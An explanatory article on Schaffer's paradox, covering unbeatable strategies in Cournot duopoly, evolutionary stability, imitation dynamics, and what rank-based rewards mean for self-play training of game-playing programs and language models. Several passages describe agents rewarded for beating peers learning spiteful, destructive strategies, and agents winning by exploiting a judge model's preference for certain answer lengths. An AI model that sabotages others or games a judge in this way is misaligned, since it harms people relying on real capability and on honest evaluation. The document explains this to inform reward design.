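# Schaffer's paradox and rank-based reward in self-play training

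## Rewards for winning and rewards for doing well

Schaffer's paradox is a result in economics about prizes for relative performance. If a firm offers a fixed bonus to whichever of its two plant managers earns the higher profit, and both plants sell the same good, the managers produce so much that neither plant makes any profit. Amir, Evstigneev and Zhitlukhin (2025), in *Contest vs. Competition in Cournot Duopoly*, named the paradox after the economist Mark Schaffer, whose 1988 and 1989 papers inspired it.

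Several ways of training AI agents offer the same kind of prize. Programs that learn chess or Go by playing against themselves receive a reward for winning but none for the quality of their moves. Developers train language models, the systems behind chatbots, on wins and losses in text games. They also reward each of a model's many attempts at one task according to its rank among the others. *ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this with travel plans and research reports, and *Reasoning Arena* (2026) calculates each attempt's reward from a tournament that compares attempts in pairs.

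*GameSmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives three good reasons to train this way in two-player games. The rules determine who won, so nobody has to grade the games. A computer can generate as many games as the training needs. And a model that plays itself always faces an opponent of its own strength, even as it improves. But none of this guarantees that the agent gets better at anything its designers want. An agent rewarded only for beating its peers might, like the two managers, become very hard to beat without becoming more capable.

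### Games, payoffs and equilibrium

In game theory, a game consists of players, the strategies available to each, and a payoff for each player under every combination of strategies. The payoff is the number the player wants to maximize. A strategy can be a single action or a random mixture of actions. In a long game such as chess, a strategy is a complete plan that gives a move for every position.

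In a zero-sum game, the payoffs add up to zero whatever the players do, so one player's gain is the other's loss. Matching pennies is a small example. Two players each show one side of a coin. The row player wins if the sides match, and the column player wins if they differ. Each cell gives the row player's payoff first.

| | Column shows heads | Column shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Row shows heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
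| **Row shows tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

In a general-sum game the players' total payoff depends on what they do. The usual example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player either cooperates or defects. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, uses these payoffs:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

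The total is 6 if both cooperate, 5 if only one does and 2 if neither does.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing only their own. In the prisoner's dilemma, if the column player cooperates, the row player gets 3 for cooperating and 5 for defecting. If the column player defects, the row player gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. The row player does better by defecting in both cases, and the same is true of the column player, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium. Each player then gets 1, but would get 3 if both cooperated.

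Matching pennies has no equilibrium in which each player always shows the same side of the coin, because in every cell of the table the loser would rather have shown the other side. In its only equilibrium, both players choose at random with equal odds, and each earns 0 on average.

Garrido-Merchán argues that reaching an equilibrium does not necessarily mean doing well, using the example of a couple who want to spend the evening together but disagree about whether to go to the opera or the football. If they meet, the one who gets their preferred event earns 2 and the other earns 1. If they miss each other, both earn nothing. Meeting at either event is an equilibrium. There is also an equilibrium in which both choose at random, miss each other five times in nine and earn an average of 2/3 each, which is worse for both than meeting at either event. A learning algorithm that has reached a Nash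 equilibrium in this game may therefore be earning as much as 2 or as little as 2/3, so reporting that it reached one is, in Garrido-Merchán's words, "not a performance claim".

### Learning by playing oneself

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for finding a good strategy by trial and error. In the standard picture, described in Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an agent observes its environment and chooses actions by a rule called its policy, which a game theorist would call a strategy. The policy is usually a neural network. Actions bring rewards, which are numbers defined by the designer, and the aim of training is to find a policy with the highest expected sum of rewards. Anything the designer wants but leaves out of the reward has no direct effect on what the agent learns.

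In a game, the environment includes an opponent, which the designer has to provide. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines self-play as using copies or earlier versions of the agent itself. A well-known example is AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go from the rules alone. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes its training as a loop.

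The network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate *v* of the final result. A search uses these outputs to explore possible continuations, then selects the moves for both sides. When the game ends, the rules determine the result *z*, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts the network to reduce the squared error (*z* − *v*)² and to bring its move probabilities closer to those from the search. The adjusted network plays both sides of the next games. AlphaZero went through 700,000 of these training steps for each of the three games it learned.

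Apart from the rules, *z* is the only outside information in the loop. Because every win for one copy is a loss for the other, the reward averaged over both sides stays at zero throughout training, however much the play improves. Li and colleagues point this out about their own language models, which play both sides of each game. To see whether the models are getting better at anything, the researchers have to test them on something else.

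### Score, margin and result

Winning is only one of the things a designer could reward. Suppose that two agents, A and B, pick apples in the same orchard, and that each agent's score is the number of apples it brings home. A can simply pick. It can first fence off the best trees, which costs A some time and costs B rather more. Or it can spend most of the day knocking down B's fruit and leaving it to rot. If B's policy stays the same throughout, the results might look like this:

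| What A does | A's score | B's score | Margin | Result for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks apples | 10 | 12 | −2 | Loss |
| Fences off trees | 7 | 6 | +1 | Win |
| Destroys B's fruit | 4 | 0 | +4 | Win |

A's absolute score is what it earns in the task, regardless of what B earns. If the designer rewards the absolute score, A does best by picking. If the designer rewards the margin, A does best by destroying B's fruit. A then gets 4 apples instead of 10, and the two agents together get 4 instead of 22. If the designer rewards only the win, fencing and destroying are equally good, and both are better than picking.

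The margin and the bare win are both relative rewards, since they depend on how A's score compares with B's. The bare win is also a rank-based reward, meaning that it depends only on the order of the scores. With more than two agents, a rank-based reward could depend on each agent's finishing place.

Rewarding a program for its margin of victory rather than only for winning can change how it plays, even when the absolute score doesn't matter. In Go, the player with more points at the end wins, and programs that follow DeepMind's AlphaGo train only on the win or loss. *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* (2018) reports that such programs choose suboptimal moves when they are ahead and often win by a small margin. This is to be expected, because a win by half a point earns the same reward as a win by thirty points.

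Rewarding the margin causes a different problem, because it can favour a move that usually loses over one that usually wins. For example, a safe move might win by half a point 90% of the time and otherwise lose by half a point, while a gamble might win by 20.5 points 30% of the time and otherwise lose by 5.5. The expected margin is 0.4 points for the safe move and 2.3 for the gamble, so a program that maximises its expected margin will gamble.

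In *Leela Zero Score*, Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues (2022) built a program of this sort. They took an open-source reimplementation of AlphaGo Zero, AlphaGo's self-taught successor, replaced the win-or-loss target with the point difference, and ran 1.4 million games of self-play on a 9×9 board. The program learned to play sensibly but stopped improving at a level below that of a comparable program with the ordinary target. It lost 14 of 15 games to a strong amateur, who co-wrote the paper, despite several times holding a clear advantage. In balanced positions it kept trying to enlarge its lead when a narrow win was available. This was a single training run on a small board, so it does not prove that training on the margin must fail, but the program showed the weakness that the arithmetic predicts.

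Some designers combine the two kinds of reward. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) describes KataGo, a Go program that maximises the sum of two terms. The first is +1 for a win or −1 for a loss, and the second rises with the point difference but levels off, so that an unlikely landslide adds little. In *Learning-based Multi-agent Race Strategies in Formula 1* (2026), the reward combines total race time, an absolute measure, with a bonus for winning. Favourable starting conditions can let a slow agent win the bonus ahead of a faster one.

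### Hard to beat and capable

Capability is how well an agent does by a standard that does not depend on which other agents are in training. Examples include its score on a fixed set of mathematics problems, the number of apples it can pick in an orchard of its own, and its win rate against a fixed panel of opponents.

Whether a policy is hard to beat depends on how it scores relative to its rivals. The extreme case is an unbeatable strategy, whose user never scores less than a rival, whatever the rival does. Defecting in the prisoner's dilemma is unbeatable because a defector gets 5 against a cooperator's 0, or 1 against another defector's 1. Yet two players who both defect get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. This cannot happen in matching pennies, where one player's payoff is always the negative of the other's. A player's margin over the rival is therefore exactly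 twice the player's score, so raising one raises the other.

Capability can rise when a model is trained on wins. Li and colleagues started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open language model, and tested it on 13 benchmarks of mathematics, knowledge, logic and spatial reasoning. The benchmarks included none of the games it trained on and did not measure success against an opponent. The model's average score rose from 45.5 to 64.9 out of 100. Most of that improvement came before the model received any reward for winning, when it learned to imitate a larger model's play and reached 62.5. Self-play, with a reward of only +1, 0 or −1, added a modest 2.4 points.

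Winning and doing well can also differ. In *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a similar model on wins and losses in games such as Werewolves, where most players must work out who is secretly on the other side. They trained it on three games, held back three others, and measured its win rate against a larger, fixed model.

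| | Trained games | Held-out games |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 56.7% | 39.7% |
| After 180 updates | 81.1% | 54.4% |
| After 240 updates | 85.6% | 44.7% |

For 180 updates, the model won more often at both the games it trained on and the other games. Over the next 60, it became even harder to beat at the trained games but lost about two thirds of its gains on the others. He et al. attribute this to ordinary overfitting. It is not an instance of Schaffer's paradox, because the opponent was a fixed model rather than a peer responding to the same incentive.

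Training made the model harder to beat for the opponent it had trained with, but not for a different opponent. When the model played the secret minority, 180 updates raised its win rate against its training opponent from 51.9% to 74.4%, while its win rate against the other opponent stayed at 37.5%.

Whether a reward for winning produces capability should depend a good deal on whether the agents can change each other's scores, as they can in the shared orchard. If A and B worked in separate orchards and B always brought home 8 apples, A's margin would be its score minus 8, and A could raise it only by picking more apples. A reward only for winning would still be a cruder signal, since it would give A no reason to pick more than 9 apples, but it would never favour destroying fruit.

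It also matters whether the designer cares about something besides the ranking. Someone who wants the strongest chess program in the world may care only about beating other programs. The firm with two plants cared about profit. Someone who trains a model on Werewolves may hope that it will reason better about other things.

In chess, the rules decide who won. Travel plans have no such rules, so a judge, either a person or another model, has to compare two plans and say which is better. An agent can then win with a better plan or with one that the judge merely happens to prefer. Zhang, Chen and colleagues mention one such preference, for answers of a certain length, among language models that act as judges.

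## Schaffer's paradox in a market with two firms

In 1921 the French mathematician Émile Borel proposed a search for "a method of play better than all others", which would give anyone who used it an advantage over everyone who did not. To mathematicians at the time, solving a game meant finding a strategy that wins, or at least never loses. They did not yet ask which strategies would be in equilibrium with each other. Amir, Evstigneev and Potapova (2021), in *Unbeatable Strategies*, trace the search back to Charles Bouton, who at the start of the century worked out a complete winning strategy for Nim, a game of taking counters from piles. For harder games such as chess, mathematicians could at most prove that one of the players has a strategy that never loses, without being able to say what it was.

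John von Neumann settled the question for two-player zero-sum games in 1928 with his minimax theorem. It states that every such game has a value if the players may choose at random among a finite number of strategies. One player has a strategy that wins at least this value on average against any opponent, and the other has a strategy that limits the average loss to this value. In 1953 Maurice Fréchet argued that Borel was nevertheless the true founder of game theory. Kjeldsen (2001), in *John von Neumann's Conception of the Minimax Theorem*, finds that von Neumann probably worked independently of Borel. Von Neumann had presented his results in Göttingen in December 1926, and by his own account he heard of Borel's notes only while correcting the proofs of his paper.

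Economists later turned to general-sum games and Nash equilibrium, and the older idea came back through biology. In 1967 William Hamilton used the word "unbeatable" for certain sex ratios among animals such as parasitic wasps, whose young mate with each other where they hatch. In the simplest version of the model, two females lay equal broods in the same host, and each maximizes her own descendants, given the other's sex ratio, when a quarter of each brood is male. But a female with more sons than this can leave more descendants than her rival, because her sons take matings from the rival's sons. The unbeatable ratio is one half, and if both females adopt it, they produce a third fewer daughters in total than they would at one quarter.

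Mark Schaffer adapted the biologists' ideas to small populations in 1988, and in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* (1989) he applied them to firms. Milton Friedman had conjectured that the firms that survive are the ones that maximise profit. Schaffer showed that this can fail when firms are large enough to affect the market. A firm may give up some profit in a way that costs its competitors more. It is then less likely to survive than if it had maximised its profit, but more likely to survive than its competitors.

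### The market and the prize

Amir and colleagues turned Schaffer's result into the contest between two plant managers described at the start. Together, the two plants supply the whole market. Plant 1 makes *q*₁ units and plant 2 makes *q*₂, and the two managers choose these amounts at the same time and independently. Each unit costs *c* to make. All units sell at one price, *P*(*Q*), which depends on the total output *Q* = *q*₁ + *q*₂ and falls as the total rises. The profit of plant *i* is the number of units it sells times what it earns on each:

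π*ᵢ* = *qᵢ*(*P*(*Q*) − *c*)

Economists call this a Cournot duopoly, after Antoine Augustin Cournot, who analysed such a market in 1838.

The firm's owner wants profit and can pay the managers for it in two ways. The first is to give each manager a fixed percentage of their own plant's profit. Each manager then maximises that profit, which produces the Nash equilibrium of the market. The second, which looks cheaper, is to pay a fixed bonus to the manager whose plant makes the higher profit, or split it equally if they tie.

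Suppose the price is 1 − *Q* and each unit costs 0.4. If plant 1's manager is paid a share of its profit, he or she maximises *q*₁(0.6 − *q*₁ − *q*₂) by making (0.6 − *q*₂)/2 units. The other manager does the same, and each output is the best response to the other only when both plants make 0.2 units. The price is then 0.6 and each plant earns 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The table gives the profits for this and two other levels of output, with plant 1's profit first.

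| | Plant 2 makes 0.15 | Plant 2 makes 0.2 | Plant 2 makes 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Plant 1 makes 0.15** | 0.045, 0.045 | 0.0375, 0.05 | 0.0225, 0.045 |
| **Plant 1 makes 0.2** | 0.05, 0.0375 | 0.04, 0.04 | 0.02, 0.03 |
| **Plant 1 makes 0.3** | 0.045, 0.0225 | 0.03, 0.02 | 0, 0 |

The owner would like each plant to make 0.15 units, which gives the highest total profit, 0.09. Profit shares give a slightly lower total, 0.08, because a manager whose rival makes 0.15 can earn more by making 0.2.

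With the prize, each manager has a reason to produce more than 0.2 units. If one produces 0.21 instead, the price falls to 0.59 and the profits become 0.0399 and 0.038. That manager gives up 0.0001 of profit but wins the whole bonus instead of half of it. A manager who produces 0.3 while the rival stays at 0.2 earns 0.03 to the rival's 0.02. Compared with the equilibrium, that manager has given up 0.01 to reduce the rival's profit by 0.02. This is spite in the technical sense of accepting a loss to cause a rival a larger one.

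### Why only one output is safe

The proof that both managers end up at 0.3 needs only the difference between the two profits:

π₁ − π₂ = (*q*₁ − *q*₂)(*P*(*Q*) − *c*)

The two plants have the same costs and sell at the same price, so they earn the same amount on each unit. Their total profits can differ only if they sell different numbers of units.

Let *Q̄* be the total output at which the price equals the cost. Amir and colleagues assume the price is above the cost for every smaller total and below it for every larger one. In the example, *Q̄* is 0.6. Suppose manager 1 makes half of *Q̄*.

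Suppose manager 1 makes half of *Q̄*. If manager 2 makes less, the total is below *Q̄* and every unit sells at a profit. Plant 1 sells more units, so it earns more. If manager 2 makes more, the total is above *Q̄* and every unit sells at a loss. Plant 2 sells more units, so it loses more. Plant 1 does better in both cases, and the two plants tie only if manager 2 also makes half of *Q̄*.

Half of *Q̄* is the only unbeatable output, since a manager who chooses anything else loses to a rival who chooses it. Two managers who want to be sure of at least half the bonus must therefore both produce half of *Q̄*. Their total output is then *Q̄*, the price equals the cost, and neither plant makes any profit.

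A plant can still lose money at the unbeatable output. If manager 1 makes 0.3 units and manager 2 makes 0.4, the price falls to 0.3. Plant 1 loses 0.03 and plant 2 loses 0.04, and manager 1 gets the bonus because plant 1 lost less.

The same output can also be profitable. If manager 2 receives a share of profit and knows that plant 1 will make 0.3 units, the best response is to cut back to 0.15. Plant 1 then earns 0.045, more than its 0.04 in equilibrium. Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd similarly showed in 1987 that a firm that gives some weight to relative profit can earn more absolute profit than an ordinary profit-maximiser. So a single manager playing the unbeatable strategy need not hurt the owner much. In the table, total profit is 0.0675 when one plant makes 0.3 and the other adapts. It drops to zero when both make 0.3, and the prize gives both managers the same reason to choose that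 output.

### Who gains and who loses

When the owner replaces profit shares with the contest prize, total output rises by half, from 0.4 to 0.6, and profit falls to zero. Returning to profit shares cuts output by a third.

| | Profit shares | Prize |
|---|---|---|
| Total output | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Price | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Total profit, before managers' pay | 0.08 | 0 |
| Buyers' surplus | 0.08 | 0.18 |
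| Profit and surplus together | 0.16 | 0.18 |

The buyers' surplus is the difference between what buyers were willing to pay and what they do pay. In this market it equals *Q*²/2. Buyers gain 0.10 from the prize, and the owner loses 0.08. On this measure the contest makes society as a whole better off, because it leads to the price and output of perfect competition. But the owner, who set up the contest to make money, earns no profit and has to pay the bonus.

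The managers gain nothing from the extra output either. Each gets half the bonus, the same as if both had produced 0.2 or both had produced 0.15.

Amir and colleagues see a second paradox in the return to profit shares. They refer to profit-seeking as competition, and point out that people usually expect competition to increase efficiency, but here it reduces output. They compare the drop to a "transformational recession", the economist János Kornai's term for the slump in eastern Europe after communism. The drop is less surprising than they make it sound, because two profit-seeking producers who have a market to themselves both hold back output to keep the price up, and the prize had stopped them from doing so.

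### Goods that are only partial substitutes

So far the plants have made identical goods, and each plant's output has lowered the other's price as much as its own. Amir and colleagues also consider two different goods with prices

*P*₁ = 1 − *q*₁ − *bq*₂ and *P*₂ = 1 − *q*₂ − *bq*₁

The number *b* measures how far one good can replace the other. At *b* = 1 the goods are identical, and as *b* approaches 0 each plant comes to have a market of its own. The formulas for each plant are:

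| | Profit shares | Prize |
|---|---|---|
| Output | (1 − *c*)/(2 + *b*) | (1 − *c*)/2 |
| Profit | (1 − *c*)²/(2 + *b*)² | (1 − *c*)²(1 − *b*)/4 |

The output under the prize does not depend on *b*. Plant 1 earns *q*₁(1 − *c* − *q*₁) − *bq*₁*q*₂, and plant 2 earns *q*₂(1 − *c* − *q*₂) − *bq*₁*q*₂. Each plant reduces the other's profit by the same amount, *bq*₁*q*₂, so this term disappears from the difference. Manager 1 therefore maximises *q*₁(1 − *c* − *q*₁), the profit that plant 1 would make if plant 2 did not exist. Manager 2 does the same for plant 2, so each produces as much as a monopolist would. This output maximises the owner's total profit when the two markets are separate, but reduces it to zero when both plants sell in the same market.

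With a unit cost of 0.4, the formulas give these results:

| *b* | Profit per plant, profit shares | Profit per plant, prize | Fall in output on returning to profit shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.040 | 0 | 33% |
| 0.75 | 0.048 | 0.023 | 27% |
| 0.5 | 0.058 | 0.045 | 20% |
| 0.25 | 0.071 | 0.068 | 11% |
| 0 | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0% |

As the overlap between the markets shrinks, the damage to profit shrinks faster. The prize destroys a fraction (3*b*² + *b*³)/4 of the plants' profit, which is all of it at *b* = 1, about 22% at *b* = 0.5, and less than 1% at *b* = 0.1. Profit disappears completely only when one plant's sales displace the other's unit for unit. When the two barely affect each other, a manager who tries to win does almost exactly what the owner wants.

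### The associated zero-sum game

The subtraction that proves the result for the two plants works for any two-player game. In *Unbeatable Strategies*, Amir and colleagues define the associated zero-sum game, which has the same players and strategies as the original. If the original game gives player 1 a payoff of *u* and player 2 a payoff of *v*, the associated game gives them *u* − *v* and *v* − *u*, respectively. A designer who rewards agents for their margin over their opponents has in effect replaced the original game with this one.

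For the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs given earlier, the row player's payoffs in the associated game are:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 0 | −5 |
| **Row defects** | 5 | 0 |

A strategy of the row player is unbeatable exactly when its row contains no negative number. Here only defection is unbeatable. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both appear as 0, although mutual cooperation gives each player three times the payoff. Adding the same amount to both players' payoffs never changes the margin, so the associated game contains no information about how well the players do together. If the original game is already zero-sum, such as matching pennies, no information is lost.

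The associated game also makes it easier to tell whether an unbeatable strategy exists. If a game has finitely many strategies and treats both players alike, von Neumann's theorem guarantees each player a strategy, possibly a random mixture, that no rival can beat on average. A single strategy that never falls behind is rarer. Amir and colleagues calculate how often one exists in zero-sum games with random payoffs. If positive and negative payoffs are equally likely, their formula implies that one of the players has such a strategy in about 66% of games with three strategies per player, but in only about 2% of games with ten. The Cournot market has an unbeatable output, despite having infinitely many possible outputs, because of the special form of its profit difference.

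An unbeatable strategy can even be the worst one available. Amir and colleagues show this with a game in which player 1 chooses a row and player 2 chooses a column. Each cell lists player 1's payoff, player 2's payoff, and player 2's lead in brackets.

| | *b*₁ | *b*₂ | *b*₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ***a*₁** | −3, −1 (+2) | 3, 1 (−2) | 2, 0 (−2) |
| ***a*₂** | 0, 1 (+1) | 4, 6 (+2) | 5, 4 (−1) |
| ***a*₃** | 1, 2 (+1) | 2, 4 (+2) | 3, 3 (0) |

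With *b*₁, player 2 finishes ahead whatever player 1 does. But *b*₁ also gives player 2 the lowest payoff in every row: −1 instead of 1 or 0, then 1 instead of 6 or 4, then 2 instead of 4 or 3. Amir and colleagues call this a Pyrrhic victory, one that harms the winner so much that it amounts to a defeat.

If both players cared only about their own payoffs, player 2 would choose *b*₂, which pays player 2 the most in every row. Player 1's best reply is *a*₂, so player 1 would get 4 and player 2 would get 6. That lead is larger than the one *b*₁ would give player 2 against *a*₂. But if player 1 cares only about winning, they can switch to *a*₁, which lowers their own payoff by 1 and player 2's by 5, so player 1 wins by 3 to 1. Player 2 can prevent this only by choosing *b*₁, with which they always win but never earn more than 2.

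Amir and colleagues remark that the victory lowers player 2's payoff by less than it lowers player 1's. This is true in every row if the alternative is *b*₃, but only when player 1 chooses *a*₁ if the alternative is *b*₂. Against *a*₂, moving from *b*₂ to *b*₁ lowers player 2's payoff by 5 and player 1's by 4, which shrinks player 2's lead from 2 to 1. In that case the move is insurance against *a*₁ rather than spite, since it hurts player 2 more than player 1.

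Rewarding the margin does slightly less harm here than rewarding the win. In the equilibrium of the associated game, player 2 chooses *b*₁ four times in five and *b*₂ otherwise, while player 1 chooses *a*₁ one time in five and *a*₂ otherwise. Their average payoffs are 0.28 and 1.48, still far below 4 and 6.

### Plants with unequal costs

The proof for the market relied on the plants having equal costs. Suppose instead that they make the same good, but a unit costs 0.4 at plant 1 and 0.3 at plant 2, and that the owner pays the managers according to the difference between their profits. Each manager again produces as much as a monopolist with its plant's cost would, so plant 1 makes 0.3 units and plant 2 makes 0.35. The price falls to 0.35, below plant 1's cost. Plant 1 loses 0.015, plant 2 earns 0.0175, and the owner is left with 0.0025. With profit shares, the two plants would have earned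 about 0.099 between them.

In *Unbeatable Strategies*, Amir and colleagues study a version in which the plants also differ in capacity, the most each can make. Without capacity limits, the plant with lower costs can always win. If that plant's capacity is small enough, the plant with higher costs has the unbeatable strategy instead. For example, if plant 1's cost is 0.4 and plant 2's is 0.38, the threshold for plant 2's capacity is about 0.232 units. If plant 2 can make at most 0.23, it will make that much and earn 0.0207, while plant 1 will make 0.3 and earn 0.021. Their total profit is about half of the 0.083 they would earn from profit shares. Amir and colleagues prove that, for small cost differences and a suitable range of capacities, the contest always leads to more output, a lower price and less profit at both plants.

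They conclude that asymmetry makes Schaffer's paradox milder. In this example, most of that effect comes from the capacity limit. If plant 2 had no limit, the same difference in costs would leave the owner with a total profit of only 0.0001.

*Unbeatable Strategies in Cournot Duopoly* (Amir, Evstigneev and Potapova, 2026) extends the comparison to unequal firms that sell different goods. In the linear market used here, the term *bq*₁*q*₂ drops out of the profit difference whatever the costs are, so a reward for the margin leads to the same outputs at every value of *b*. With costs of 0.4 and 0.3 and *b* = 0.5, the plants make 0.0375 and 0.07. Together, that is about 78% of what they would earn under profit shares, roughly the same percentage as for equal plants with the same *b*. Separating the markets therefore protects the owner much more reliably than a difference in costs does.

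Unequal costs matter more when the owner pays a fixed prize for the win and ignores the margin. If the goods are again identical, with costs of 0.4 for plant 1 and 0.3 for plant 2 and no capacity limits, plant 2 beats plant 1 with any output between about 0.17 and 0.53. That range includes 0.267, the amount plant 2 would make if its manager received a share of profit. Manager 2 can therefore win without overproducing, and manager 1, who cannot win, has no reason to prefer one output to another. Amir and colleagues note that asymmetric games typically have several unbeatable strategies, if they have any, and that choosing between them requires a further criterion. The prize does not provide one, so the stronger manager is not forced to waste the owner's money but has no reason to save it either. Overproduction is necessary only against a close rival, which an agent in self-play always has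 because its opponents are copies of itself.

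## How selection and imitation lead to unbeatable strategies

The two plant managers end up at 0.3 units because each works out that no other output is safe. Natural selection involves no such reasoning, and neither does a training algorithm that makes small changes to a neural network and keeps those that raise its reward. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), Alchian proposed treating the economy as a similar process that selects among the actions firms happen to try, so that no firm needs the foresight to maximise its profit. Milton Friedman still expected the surviving firms to behave like profit-maximisers, but in a market with few firms they can behave more like the two managers.

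### Stability in small populations

Biologists call a strategy evolutionarily stable if, once a whole population uses it, a few mutants with a different strategy cannot spread. The usual definition assumes an infinite population whose members meet in random pairs. A mutant and an ordinary member then face the same mix of opponents, and one mutant has no noticeable effect on the others' payoffs. The mutant can spread only if its strategy earns more than the ordinary one would in its place. A strategy that resists all mutants is therefore a Nash equilibrium strategy.

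In a small population, the mutant and the ordinary members do not face the same opponents. If one of two firms changes its output, it competes with an ordinary firm, while the ordinary firm competes with a mutant. Schaffer's 1988 definition takes this into account. As Vallee and Yildizoglu (2007), in *Convergence in Finite Cournot Oligopoly with Social and Individual Learning*, explain, it requires that when one mutant is present, every ordinary member earns at least as much as the mutant does. If π(*x*, *y*) is the payoff for using *x* against *y*, a strategy *x*\* is stable in a population of two when

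π(*x*\*, *x*) ≥ π(*x*, *x*\*) for every *x*

This is also the definition of an unbeatable strategy. It doesn't depend on whether the mutant gains or loses by deviating, so a mutant that harms itself can still spread if it harms the others more.

*Insuperable strategies in two-player and reducible multi-player games* (Chalub and Souza, 2025) describes a game in which this depends on the size of the population. Each player can put one unit of money into a pool, which is multiplied by *r* and split equally among all players, whether or not they contributed. With two players and *r* = 3, each unit returns 1.5 to its owner, so contributing pays. If both contribute, each gains 2. If only one does, the contributor gains 0.5 and the other gains 1.5. Holding back therefore costs a player 0.5 but costs the other player 1.5, so selection for the higher payoff favours it until nobody contributes and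 nobody gains anything. With ten players, a unit returns only 0.3 to its owner, so self-interest is enough to explain holding back, without spite.

The Cournot market shows a similar effect of size. For any number of firms, the only stable output is the competitive one, at which price equals cost. In the market with a unit cost of 0.4, the competitive output is 0.6, while *n* profit-seeking firms would together produce 0.6*n*/(*n* + 1). That is 0.4 for two firms, about 0.55 for ten and 0.594 for a hundred. Competition among a hundred profit-seeking firms would therefore remove nearly all the profit that spite could destroy.

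But a large population does not always protect against spite. *Pairwise Competition and the Replicator Equation* (Morgan and Steiglitz, 2003) shows this with the hawk-dove game, in which two animals compete for a resource. Two doves share it, a hawk takes it from a dove, and two hawks fight over it. A hawk never earns less than its opponent, but a population of hawks can do badly because fights lower their payoffs. Standard models compare how well each type does on average against the whole population. Morgan and Steiglitz also let survival depend on who did better in a single contest. They simulated 1,000 animals with a resource worth 0.4 and a fight that reduces the two hawks' combined payoff by 0.6. The last column gives the average an animal earns per contest, calculated from these payoffs.

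| Weight on the single contest | Hawks out of 1,000 | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 667 | 0.067 |
| 0.1 | 815 | 0.001 |
| 0.2 | 1,000 | −0.1 |
| 0.4 | 1,000 | −0.1 |

With a weight of zero, the population settles at the ordinary equilibrium. A weight of one fifth is enough to eliminate the doves. Every contest is then a fight, and the average animal loses by taking part. Morgan and Steiglitz think the weight is probably small in nature, but it would be one in a knockout tournament that copies the winner of each match.

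Schaffer's argument against Friedman depends on the same comparison between rivals. A firm that always produces 0.3 units earns twice as much profit as a profit-maximising rival, which cuts its output to 0.15. If the less profitable firm fails and a copy of the survivor replaces it, both firms produce 0.3 and neither earns a profit. Friedman's conjecture is more plausible where each firm is too small to affect its rivals. Even then, as *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* points out, prices change as some firms grow and others shrink, so the conditions that made a firm profitable may not last.

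### Copying the better earner

Copying alone leads to the same result, even if no firm goes bankrupt. If both plants make 0.2 units and one raises its output to 0.3, its profit falls but is still higher than the other's. If the other plant's manager copies the better earner, that plant also switches to 0.3, and both profits fall to zero.

If one plant now raises its output to 0.35, the price drops to 0.35, below the unit cost. That plant loses 0.0175 and the other loses 0.015, so the first plant goes back to 0.3. If it instead cuts output to 0.2, its profit rises from zero to 0.02. But its rival earns 0.03, so the first plant again goes back to 0.3, and its profit returns to zero.

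The profit difference in this market can be rewritten to show why copying always leads the same way:

π₁ − π₂ = (*q*₂ − 0.3)² − (*q*₁ − 0.3)²

The plant whose output is closer to 0.3 earns more, so copying the better earner can move a plant closer to 0.3 but never further away.

Vega-Redondo (1997), in *The Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*, proved a general version of this result for any number of firms that sell the same good and have the same costs. In each period, the firms copy the output of whichever firm earned the most in the previous period, but occasionally a firm picks an output at random. As these random choices become rarer, the share of time that all firms spend at the competitive, or Walrasian, output approaches 100%.

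Random choices matter because firms that all make 0.2 have nothing else to copy. Whatever output the firms share, a single firm that randomly picks the competitive output earns more than the others, and they copy it. Once all firms make the competitive output, a single firm that leaves it earns less than the others, so they don't follow, and moving the market away takes at least two random choices at once. If two firms each experiment in one period out of 100, both do so in the same period only once in 10,000 periods. *Submodularity and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (Schipper, 2001) extended the theorem to other games in which rivals affect a player only through a total, such as the use of a shared resource.

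The theorem is more sensitive to costs. In *Imitation and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (2008), Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues show that it fails if firms differ even slightly in fixed costs, which they pay whatever they produce. In the long run, the market then spends some time at every outcome in which all firms produce the same amount. The two plants help show why. Suppose that both produce 0.3 and that plant 2's fixed costs are lower by 0.001. If plant 2 happens to drop to 0.28, plant 1 earns 0.0004 more on its sales, but plant 2 still has the higher profit. Plant 1 then copies plant 2's mistake, and a series of small mistakes like this can move both plants far from 0.3.

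### When an imitator can be exploited

Peter Duersch, Jörg Oechssler and Burkhard Schipper had people play a Cournot duopoly against computers with various learning rules. On average, the people easily beat every program except the one that copied the better earner. *Unbeatable Imitation* (Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper, 2010) explains why. Their imitator copies its opponent's last action if that action earned strictly more than its own, and otherwise repeats its own. They match it against the toughest opponent they can define, one who knows the rule and the imitator's starting action, never makes a mistake, and wants only to build the largest total lead.

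In many games, this opponent's total lead can never exceed the largest lead possible in a single round, however long play continues. Duersch and colleagues call imitation "essentially unbeatable" in such games, which include the prisoner's dilemma, every other symmetric game with two actions, and the Cournot duopoly with linear demand. In the duopoly, if the imitator starts by producing 0.2, an opponent can lead it first to 0.25 and then to 0.3, gaining 0.0075 and then 0.0025. Jumping straight to 0.3 gains the same total of 0.01 in one round. Either way, the imitator ends up producing 0.3, and the opponent cannot get further ahead.

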